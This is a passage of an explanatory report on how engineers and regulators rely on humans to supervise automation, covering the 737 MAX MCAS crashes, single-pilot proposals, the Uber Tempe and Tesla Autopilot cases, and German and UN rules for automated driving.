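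The FAA responded with an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to use the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, the reading from the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off. The captain only partly countered the first MCAS activation. After the second, the crew apparently used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling hard to hold the nose up. The flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact, which suggests the crew had turned the trim motor back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the aircraft dived into the ground. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346.

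The NTSB listed four of Boeing's assumptions, which can be compared with what the three crews did.

| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise the fault and can counter it with normal control movements | The crews had to find it among a stall warning and conflicting displays |
| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian crew had to keep pulling against a badly trimmed aircraft |
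| Pilots immediately trim away the extra force on the controls | The second Lion Air crew did so repeatedly, but the Ethiopian captain's first correction was only partial |
| Trained crews carry out the memorised procedure | The first Lion Air crew did so after several activations, the second never used the cutout switches, and the Ethiopian crew apparently reversed them |

### How Boeing tested its assumptions

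Boeing had put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabilizer as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column grow heavier. Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that could have caused the movement, so the column did not shake and there were no airspeed or altitude alerts. The test measured how pilots handled a single symptom, but the accident crews faced several at once and had to work out which mattered most. Reactor designers in the 1970s had made a similar mistake when they concentrated on large pipe breaks.

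The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said neither Boeing nor the FAA had correctly predicted how the crews would respond, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019). But the NTSB found that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and that Boeing used them for all its models. A joint 2002 study by the FAA and industry had warned that no method existed to estimate how likely crews were to make errors with a particular design.

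The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked that Boeing and other manufacturers redo assessments that had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, taking into account every alert the fault could set off. It also asked for validated methods of testing such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first.

Investigators disagreed about how much the pilots were to blame. Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, attributed the second crash to MCAS. The NTSB accepted that MCAS was a cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. The first Lion Air crew showed that recovery was possible, but a design is safe only if nearly every crew can recover. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that an uncorrected fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. According to the House committee,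 that estimate assumed 99 of every 100 crews would react correctly within ten seconds.

### The 2020 statute and later rules

The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. They must also train for the failure in a simulator. Most of these changes make the aircraft less dependent on pilots responding quickly, which is a better remedy than telling them to respond faster.

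In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. Safety assessments of significant design changes must also use realistic pilot response times. The FAA had long let manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. It must now check the assumptions about human behaviour behind any critical design feature before it lets them approve that feature.

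The act also barred the FAA from approving new airliners after December 2022 unless their alerting systems helped crews prioritize problems. The requirement would have applied to two versions of the 737 MAX still awaiting approval. Shortly before the deadline, Congress exempted designs already in the approval process. In return, it required other improvements to the MAX, including an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence a false stall warning.

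The FAA completed two major rules in 2024. One, issued in April, requires aircraft manufacturers to run safety management systems, formal programmes for finding and controlling hazards. The other updated the standards for system safety assessments and took effect in September, with new guidance replacing a 1988 circular. Neither rule sets a standard response time or the number of crews that must succeed in a simulator. Much therefore still depends on which failures a manufacturer chooses to simulate and whether the FAA objects.

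### Proposals to fly with one pilot

On long flights, airlines carry a third or fourth pilot so that the pilots can take turns resting. Manufacturers have proposed extended minimum crew operations, in which the plane carries only two pilots and one flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. A later step would be single-pilot operations from take-off to landing. Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost* traces the European effort to 2017, when Airbus and Dassault approached the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Airbus also worked with Cathay Pacific on reduced crews for long flights, which they hoped to introduce by 2025.

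EASA commissioned a study of whether one pilot in the cruise could be as safe as two. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on research literature, interviews, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. In the experiments, one pilot was away from the cockpit for 150 minutes, including time to wake up properly and hear a briefing. European rules already let one pilot fly alone while the other naps in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes and then waits another 20 before taking control. The proposal for one pilot in the cruise would make these periods much longer.

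Incapacitation is the most obvious danger when only one pilot is in the cockpit. In an older study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could detect incapacitation as well as a second pilot, especially when it is partial. Cabin crew could check every 15 minutes, but they would take seven and a half minutes on average to find a collapsed pilot. Many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

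Waking the other pilot does not restore a full crew at once, because sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can impair judgment for up to 35 minutes. The pilots in the simulator thought a fixed recovery period was unrealistic in an emergency, especially if the sleeping pilot was the captain. If the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot would have perhaps 15 seconds to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask.

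The pilot left at the controls would have little to do and nobody to talk to, which would make the vigilance problem especially acute. In one experiment, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The pilot would also have nobody to check their decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned.

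One result was more favorable to the idea, since crews dealt with an engine fire equally well after an interrupted rest period. But few crews took part. The resting pilot was also already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment did not test the hardest case, in which a fire starts while that pilot is still resting.

The study concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate equivalent safety, which is different from showing that the concept is unsafe. Manufacturers had not supplied details of the systems meant to support a lone pilot, so the researchers could not judge how well they would work. EASA accepted the conclusion with "current cockpit design taken as a reference". It now plans to focus on a "smart cockpit" that eases the crew's workload and monitors their alertness, and to gather evidence from flights that still have two pilots. Those flights are a cautious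 way to test whether a monitor can detect a drowsy pilot, but they will reveal less about how pilots behave when they are alone and know that nobody else is watching.

### The dispute and where it stands

Supporters of letting one pilot fly alone during cruise argue that little happens in that phase, that pilots are expensive and scarce, and that crews have been shrinking since the 1950s, when an airliner might carry five people in the cockpit. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, objects that the main purpose is to extend the limits on flying time by giving two pilots longer rests in flight. *Two Pilots Always on the Flight Deck*, from the American pilots' union ALPA, argues that crews need relief pilots to rest safely on long flights.

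The unions have an interest in preserving jobs, as manufacturers have in selling new aircraft, but the study supports part of the unions' case. Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators let two-pilot crews work longer, and fatigue was already one of the study's main concerns.

After the study appeared, FLYER reported that the European Cockpit Association regards the idea as stalled for now. EASA has not given up on more automation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency was moving towards AI requirements for particular areas of aviation, while developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne.

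American regulators have recently become stricter about small jets. Since 1984 the FAA had granted exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations designed for two. It first argued that no data specifically showed a loss of safety, and that the exemptions would produce data for a possible general rule. In late September 2026 the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) ended the exemptions, citing safety concerns and widespread violations of their conditions. AVweb's *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* reported that a review of 14 training organisations had led the FAA to refuse or withdraw 13 exemptions, and that the violations included falsified records.

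The FAA also found that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had about twice as many accidents per aircraft as Citations approved for one pilot. This is weak evidence about crew size, because the accident rates per hour would be the same if the exempted jets each flew twice as many hours. The exempted jets are also older designs, so a comparison with the same models flown by two pilots would have been more informative. As with train crews, much depends on which side has the burden of proof.

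AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* reported that in October the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said he would consider extra training and aircraft modifications as a way to restore single-pilot flying, but only if they gave an equivalent level of safety. The agency had announced no change to its policy.

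## Drivers who supervise automation: Uber in Tempe and Tesla Autopilot

A driver supervising a car's automation may have a few seconds to deal with a fault and nobody to help, whereas an airline pilot supervising an autopilot has years of training, a colleague in the next seat and, at cruising height, some time to deal with most faults. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator whose job was to supervise it was looking down. American regulators have since reviewed hundreds of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver assistance system that ordinary owners supervise. European law now requires new cars to warn drivers who look away from the road for too long.

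### How the Tempe crash happened

Uber's self-driving division was testing Volvo SUVs, fitted with its own automated driving system, on roads it had already mapped. Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March, one of these cars was travelling at about 45 mph along a lit road. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the system classified her as the car approached.

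| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
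| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it therefore had no history of her movement. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. The system tracked her for more than four seconds before it predicted a collision.

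By then, avoiding Herzberg required harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. In such cases, the software suppressed braking for one second to check the hazard and give the operator a chance to take over. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. When the delay ended, the system still could not avoid the collision within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

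The one-second delay probably did less harm than the system's failure to predict Herzberg's path sooner. The car was about 22 metres from her when the delay began. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would have needed more than a second to reach the maximum the system allowed. Without the delay, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph, or a little over 20 mph with the faster build-up that Uber permitted after the crash. To avoid her, the system needed an earlier prediction. Uber later simulated the crash with revised software that kept an object's history when its classification changed, and that version began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact.

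The Volvo's own emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't designed to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, and its factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulations assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicle safety, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided it or slowed down considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on which commands the brakes should follow first, so that both systems could run together.

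### What Uber expected of the operator

Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. According to a streaming service's records, her account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators noted unusual events, but the tablet recorded no input from her at that time.

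An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to see Herzberg and respond. She becomes visible in the car's video only about two seconds before the collision, but investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see much further than the camera. In a police test there, an officer spotted a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. He was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the distance is a poor estimate of when an ordinary driver would have noticed her, but the test does show that the lighting was adequate.

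A reactor engineer would call the operator's intervention a credited human action, meaning one that the safety analysis relies on, but the system alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact. About 19 minutes earlier, Vasquez had taken control three seconds after a different alert, which is quick for a routine handover but would have been too slow here. Uber therefore depended on her to notice the hazard without an alert, on a route that its cars had driven about 50,000 times and she had completed 73 times in autonomous mode.

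Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which let it run more cars. This removed a second person who could watch the road and who would have noticed the operator watching a television programme. An inward-facing camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the video, and when they did it was usually after a report of misconduct. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators this way breaking the ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the others. They never reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash, and in the last quarter of 2017 Uber gave her an award for her performance.

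Uber resumed tests in December 2018 with three measures it could have taken before Herzberg's death: two people in each car, a top speed of 25 mph, and a camera system that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds.

### Who faced charges

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It said that Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and protection against complacency contributed to the crash, as did Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The board does not assign legal fault, and American law bars its reports as evidence in damages suits.

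The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. In a one-page letter, that county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons. She also thought the video probably misrepresented the scene, and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. The case then went back to the first office, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020.

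In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed this account against the prosecution's. If it was true, she was still looking away from the road, but at a phone her employer had given her to use.

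Uber settled with the family, and Arizona's governor stopped its tests in the state. Nobody else faced criminal charges.

### Was she a moral crumple zone?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with the Tempe crash. Elish uses the term for an operator who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails, which protects the technology as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. One of her main cases is Three Mile Island, where early headlines blamed human error and news coverage mentioned the control room's design much later, if at all. In Tempe, the police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges.

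Not every failure of an automated system produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the public blamed the software. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and that the facts emerged only after months of inquiry. She expects the operator to take the blame when an accident is sudden and well publicised and the operator was visibly in a position to act. The Tempe crash had all of these features, and there was video of Vasquez's face.

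Prosecutors replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". The argument is strong because she had a clear windscreen, working brakes, three weeks of training and a rule against using her phone, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had a misleading panel. She had seconds to respond, and because she was supervising a prototype, she had to watch the road throughout, as a driver does at Level 2. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, focuses on the wrong difficulty when it asks whether anybody could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. It also describes the car as Level 3, but a Level 3 driver may look away until the car asks for help.

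An essay published by the Prindle Institute argues that a negligent driver remains blameworthy for a crash even if others share the responsibility, but that designers often seem better candidates for blame because they have time to think. Both claims fit the Tempe crash. Vasquez controlled where she looked, but Uber made one person's attention the last safeguard, switched off another safeguard, and had already caught 18 people doing what she did. Her lawyer told the court that a crash had been bound to happen eventually.

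The term therefore fits the overall outcome better than her conduct. She was partly to blame, but she was the only defendant in a case with several serious failures. Uber reached a settlement and lost its Arizona programme. Elish also limits her argument to public perceptions of blame and leaves theories of legal liability aside, so a conviction cannot refute it. The more practical objection to the prosecution is that punishing one operator does little to protect other pedestrians, whereas the second operator, the live camera and the Volvo's brakes would have helped any operator.

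### The Autopilot investigation

Vasquez was a paid, trained operator, whereas a Tesla owner needs only a driving licence. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. For years Tesla checked this mainly by detecting whether the driver was applying a slight turning force to the steering wheel.

In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation after Teslas using Autopilot hit stopped emergency vehicles. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* describes what the agency had found by 2022. In crashes with usable video, the emergency vehicles were visible for an average of eight seconds. In 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action in the last two to five seconds, although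 the cars had detected the drivers' hands on the wheel. The cars had no other measure of whether drivers were paying attention. Nine of the 11 cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before the collision, and four gave none at all.

NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It excluded about half, for reasons such as another vehicle being at fault or inadequate data, and InsideEVs reports that it sorted the remaining 467 into three categories. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. In the others, the car left the road, sometimes on a slippery surface. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* also reports 49 serious injuries, and 78 crashes in which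 drivers had at least five seconds to avoid the hazard but neither braked nor steered.

These figures cannot show whether Autopilot makes driving more or less dangerous, because they don't include the number of miles driven with and without it on similar roads. The crash count is also incomplete, because Tesla mostly learned of crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's strong control of the car and ease of use encouraged drivers to trust it, while its controls did not do enough to ensure that they paid attention. Other manufacturers' systems combined these features differently. The agency thus treated inattention as a predictable result of the design, as the NTSB had in the Uber case. In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, the NTSB had already asked six manufacturers to find better ways of sensing whether a driver was engaged.

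### The recall and the query that followed

NHTSA had no standard for how a car should monitor a driver who supervises it, so it relied on its power over safety defects. On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars, nearly all the cars with Autopilot it had sold in the United States. The remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver used automatic steering on unsuitable roads, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis but agreed to the recall.

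The Washington Times (2024) reported that the agency opened a new investigation into the recall on the day it published its findings. Cars with the new software had already been in at least 20 crashes. Part of the remedy also took effect only if the owner opted in, and a driver could easily reverse it. The opt-in is more concerning than the crash count, because the drivers most likely to misuse Autopilot are probably the least likely to choose closer supervision. Twenty crashes among two million cars do not prove that the update failed, since even an excellent remedy would leave some crashes.

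Tesla's later system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), also steers through junctions and city streets, but it is still driver assistance. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million cars after reports that the system had run red lights or driven into oncoming lanes. In March 2026 the agency upgraded a separate investigation, into how the system performs in glare, fog and dust, to cover about 3.2 million cars. Both investigations concern mistakes that an attentive driver might correct, so the agency again has to decide how far a manufacturer can rely on drivers to correct them.

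### How a jury divided the fault

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

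McGee admitted that he had not been watching, and he settled separately. The case against Tesla went to a federal jury in Miami, which heard that he had kept his foot on the accelerator and so overridden the automatic speed control. Tesla argued that no car could have prevented the crash in those circumstances. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had monitored them poorly and had oversold the system. On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensation at $129 million, and Tesla's share was

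0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, for a total of about $243 million. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

McGee's lapse was as plain as Vasquez's, and the jury gave him most of the fault, but unlike the criminal court in the Tempe case, it could also assign a share to the manufacturer. A criminal court tries each defendant separately and cannot divide fault this way, so when prosecutors charge only the driver, the case leaves out the designer's share. After a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in December 2019 and killed two people, California prosecutors charged only the driver with manslaughter, and he received probation.

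Juries in other crashes may divide fault differently than the Miami jury did. In 2023, two California juries found for Tesla in Autopilot cases. Most of the money awarded in Miami was punitive damages for Tesla's conduct, which the jury set separately from Tesla's share in causing the crash.

Marketing matters to liability because drivers form their idea of a system partly from its name. In 2022, California's motor vehicle department accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding against Tesla, which exposed the company to a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state. The department gave Tesla time to comply, and in February 2026 it announced that Tesla had stopped using the name Autopilot in its Californian marketing, which ended the threat of suspension. The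 change may help future buyers, but owners who have driven for years without trouble have learned from experience to trust the car.

### Rules that police attention

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets international requirements for driver assistance systems that both steer and control speed. The European Union and many other parties apply UN vehicle regulations, but the United States does not. The regulation requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. If the driver looks away for about five seconds, the car must ask them to look back at the road. If they don't respond, the car must strengthen the warning with sound or vibration, then tell them to take direct control. If they still don't react, they count as unavailable, and the car must bring itself to a stop. Drivers who repeatedly let this sequence finish can't use the system again until they restart the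 car. Manufacturers must also not exaggerate what the system can do.

European law also covers drivers who use no automation. Since 7 July 2026 every new car sold in the EU must have a distraction warning system, a rule that had already applied to newly introduced models for two years. The system must follow the driver's gaze, which in practice means a camera pointed at the face (Popa, 2026, *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*). It must warn a driver who looks down for 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h, or for 6 seconds at speeds between 20 and 50 km/h. The law restricts what the car may store and bars it from passing the data to others, so the camera cannot serve as a record for the police or an insurer.

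Such limits would probably not have prevented the Tempe crash. Vasquez looked down six seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 72 km/h. The EU warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and she would have needed to be braking hard about half a second later to stop in time. Few people could react that fast after looking at a phone. Under the UN limit, the first request would have come one second before impact, just as she looked up anyway.

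Either system would have been more useful earlier in the trip. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. Her 26.5-second glance came on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. A warning then might have made her put the phone away, and the UN sequence might have gone as far as stopping the car. The shorter glances would not have reached either limit, though together they took up much of her attention. A rule that also counted the share of time spent looking away would have detected this pattern better.

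### Whether warnings restore attention

The rules assume that a warning makes a driver attentive again. Research on automation explains why attention lapses. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), whose experiment the NTSB cited, had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched the engines. The volunteers noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between good and poor. People who only monitored the system caught nearly all of its failures, at least in the experiment's short sessions. Drivers who use a phone take on a second task, and a car that performs well every day gives them no reason to check on it.

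Longer use makes the problem worse. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology observed 20 people driving loaned cars for a month. By the end, drivers with a lane-centring system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

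In a test of Tesla's attention warnings that the IIHS published in 2024, fourteen people drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings. In about half of these cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers typically responded within about three seconds, and after the first week 64 percent fewer warnings escalated beyond the first stage. But over the same period, drivers learned how to satisfy the system and spent more time around the warnings looking away, with their hands off the wheel or doing something else. The sample was small and the warnings relied on the steering wheel, so the result is a poor guide to how drivers adapt to camera monitoring, which is harder to satisfy with a nudge of the wheel.

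A driver who is watching the road may still fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had 106 people supervise a car with highly reliable automation on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been told explicitly about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle. The true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 39 percent.

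People may trust a car more on a test track than on a public road, so the rate may be lower in traffic, but the mistake looks like automation bias. A camera would have rated all 21 as attentive. Gaze monitoring can catch a driver watching television, but regulators still need automatic emergency braking for the driver who looks straight at an obstacle and waits for the car to stop.

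## Germany: the alert driver and the technical supervisor

German law has created two human roles for cars that drive themselves. Since 2017 a driver may look away from the road while an automated system drives, but must stay alert enough to take over. Since 2021 a vehicle may also drive with nobody at the wheel, as long as a person called the technical supervisor can reach it remotely. Unlike a driver using driver assistance, neither has to watch the road continuously to catch the system's mistakes.

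### A treaty that requires a driver

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic commits its member states to common traffic rules so that people can drive across borders. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and every driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times. Germany and most other European countries are parties, but the United States is not.

Driver assistance fits these rules because the driver is still driving, but Level 3 automation fits them badly because it lets the driver do something else. In 2018 the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, wrote that Level 3 had until recently been unlawful or at least legally doubtful. An amendment that took effect on 23 March 2016 removed part of the difficulty, though the car still needed a driver. The amendment treats an automated system as compatible with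 the driver's duty of control if the system meets UN vehicle regulations, or if the driver can override it or switch it off.

In July 2020 eight governments, including those of France, Sweden and Russia, proposed a further change (UN Economic Commission for Europe [UNECE], 2020). The resulting Article 34bis has been in force since 14 July 2022. According to a UK government memorandum (2021), the article deems the requirement for a driver to be satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the technical and traffic rules of the country it is in.

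The treaty still requires a driver, but an approved automated driving system can meet that requirement. Each country decides what people, if any, must support the system, and its approval applies only within its own territory. Germany passed its law on driverless vehicles a year before Article 34bis took effect, which may partly explain why that law requires a person who can switch the vehicle off.

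### The driver who may look away

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in June 2017 to allow Level 3 driving. Under section 1b, the driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls while the system drives, but must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, roughly "ready to perceive". According to a Bundestag paper on the law, the driver must take back control without delay if the system requests it, or if the driver recognises, or should recognise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. A burst tyre or other motorists sounding their horns would probably count as obvious circumstances.

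The second duty is hard to define. The law allows the driver to look away from the road, and a driver who is reading will miss much of what a watching driver would see. "Obvious" must therefore mean obvious to someone who is not looking at the road, as a loud bang or a violent jolt would be. If a court read the word more strictly, the driver would have to supervise the system again and would gain little from being allowed to look away.

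Under section 1a, the system must be able to steer, control speed, obey traffic law, and let the driver override it or switch it off at any time. It must also warn a driver who uses it in the wrong conditions, for instance by using a motorway system on a country road. It must recognise when a person has to take over and alert them with enough time to do so, but the act gives no figure for how much time is enough. An ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry recommended in June 2017 that designers make sudden emergency handovers virtually unnecessary.

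A person who activates the system legally remains the driver, even with both hands off the wheel. The law firm Rödl & Partner objects in *Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren* that automated systems still do not fit into the act, because the old roles of driver and owner continue with all their duties. The objection has some merit in the driver's case, because German law presumes that the driver is at fault after an accident unless they can show that they took proper care.

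Keeping the owner's role helps victims because the owner is liable for harm the car causes, whether or not anybody was at fault. The only general excuse is force majeure, and a defect in the car's automation does not normally qualify. Victims can claim directly from the owner's insurer. For accidents involving automated driving, lawmakers doubled the ceiling on compensation for death and injury to €10 million. The victim does not have to prove whether the person or the software failed. In the Florida case against Tesla, it took more than six years to get a verdict on that question.

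The insurer does have to answer that question if it wants its money back from the manufacturer. Section 63a of the act therefore requires the car to record the time and its position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system requests a takeover, or a fault occurs. The record could show that the driver took the wheel seven seconds after the request, but not whether the driver had understood the traffic by then. According to the research service's *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), insurers' claims against manufacturers often fail because the insurers cannot prove a specific breach of duty and have limited access to the system's data. A new EU directive on product liability expressly treats software as a product and eases the burden of proof in technically complex cases. It gave member states until 9 December 2026 to adapt their laws.

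### Ten seconds' notice

The German act gives no figure, but UN Regulation 157 does. The regulation sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads. The first version, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, took effect in January 2021 and covered speeds up to 60 km/h. In January 2023, an amendment took effect that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules for automatic lane changes.

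The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. The system issues one when it approaches the end of the stretch of road it can handle or meets an unexpected problem, such as missing lane markings, and it keeps driving while it waits. It must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. UNECE explains that the car must also suspend whatever the driver was watching or doing on its built-in displays. If the driver does not take over, the car switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand began before starting this manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe fault.

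The car must also check throughout the journey that somebody is available to take over. The driver has to be in the seat with the belt fastened, and the system looks for signs of availability such as blinking, deliberate movement or use of the controls. A driver may therefore look away but may not sleep or climb into the back. Macau Business' *UN adopts 1st intl regulation for level 3 automation in heavy vehicles* describes similar checks in the UN's extension of the regulation beyond cars.

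If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve by itself. This is the most important difference from Uber's test car in Tempe, which held back its own braking to give the operator a chance to act. The ten seconds are for problems that the car can see coming. To give the driver the full ten seconds and still stop before the problem, it needs a warning distance of

D = 10 × v + v² / (2 × 4),

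where v is the speed in metres per second and 4 metres per second squared is the braking that the regulation normally allows in this manoeuvre.

| Speed | Distance covered in ten seconds | Distance to brake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 170 m | 30 m | 200 m |
| 95 km/h | 260 m | 90 m | 350 m |
| 130 km/h | 360 m | 160 m | 520 m |

The car can take this distance from a map when it is approaching the end of a motorway, but it depends on its sensors for roadworks that are not on the map. If they detect the roadworks 250 metres ahead, the car can complete the whole sequence only at speeds up to 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. At higher speeds it has to slow down while it waits for the driver. Stopping in a motorway lane is also dangerous, especially when the traffic behind is fast. The fallback therefore works best in the slow traffic for which the UN first wrote the regulation.

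### Hands on the wheel and understanding the road

Most people can take the wheel within ten seconds. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. The experiments measured the time from a takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds.

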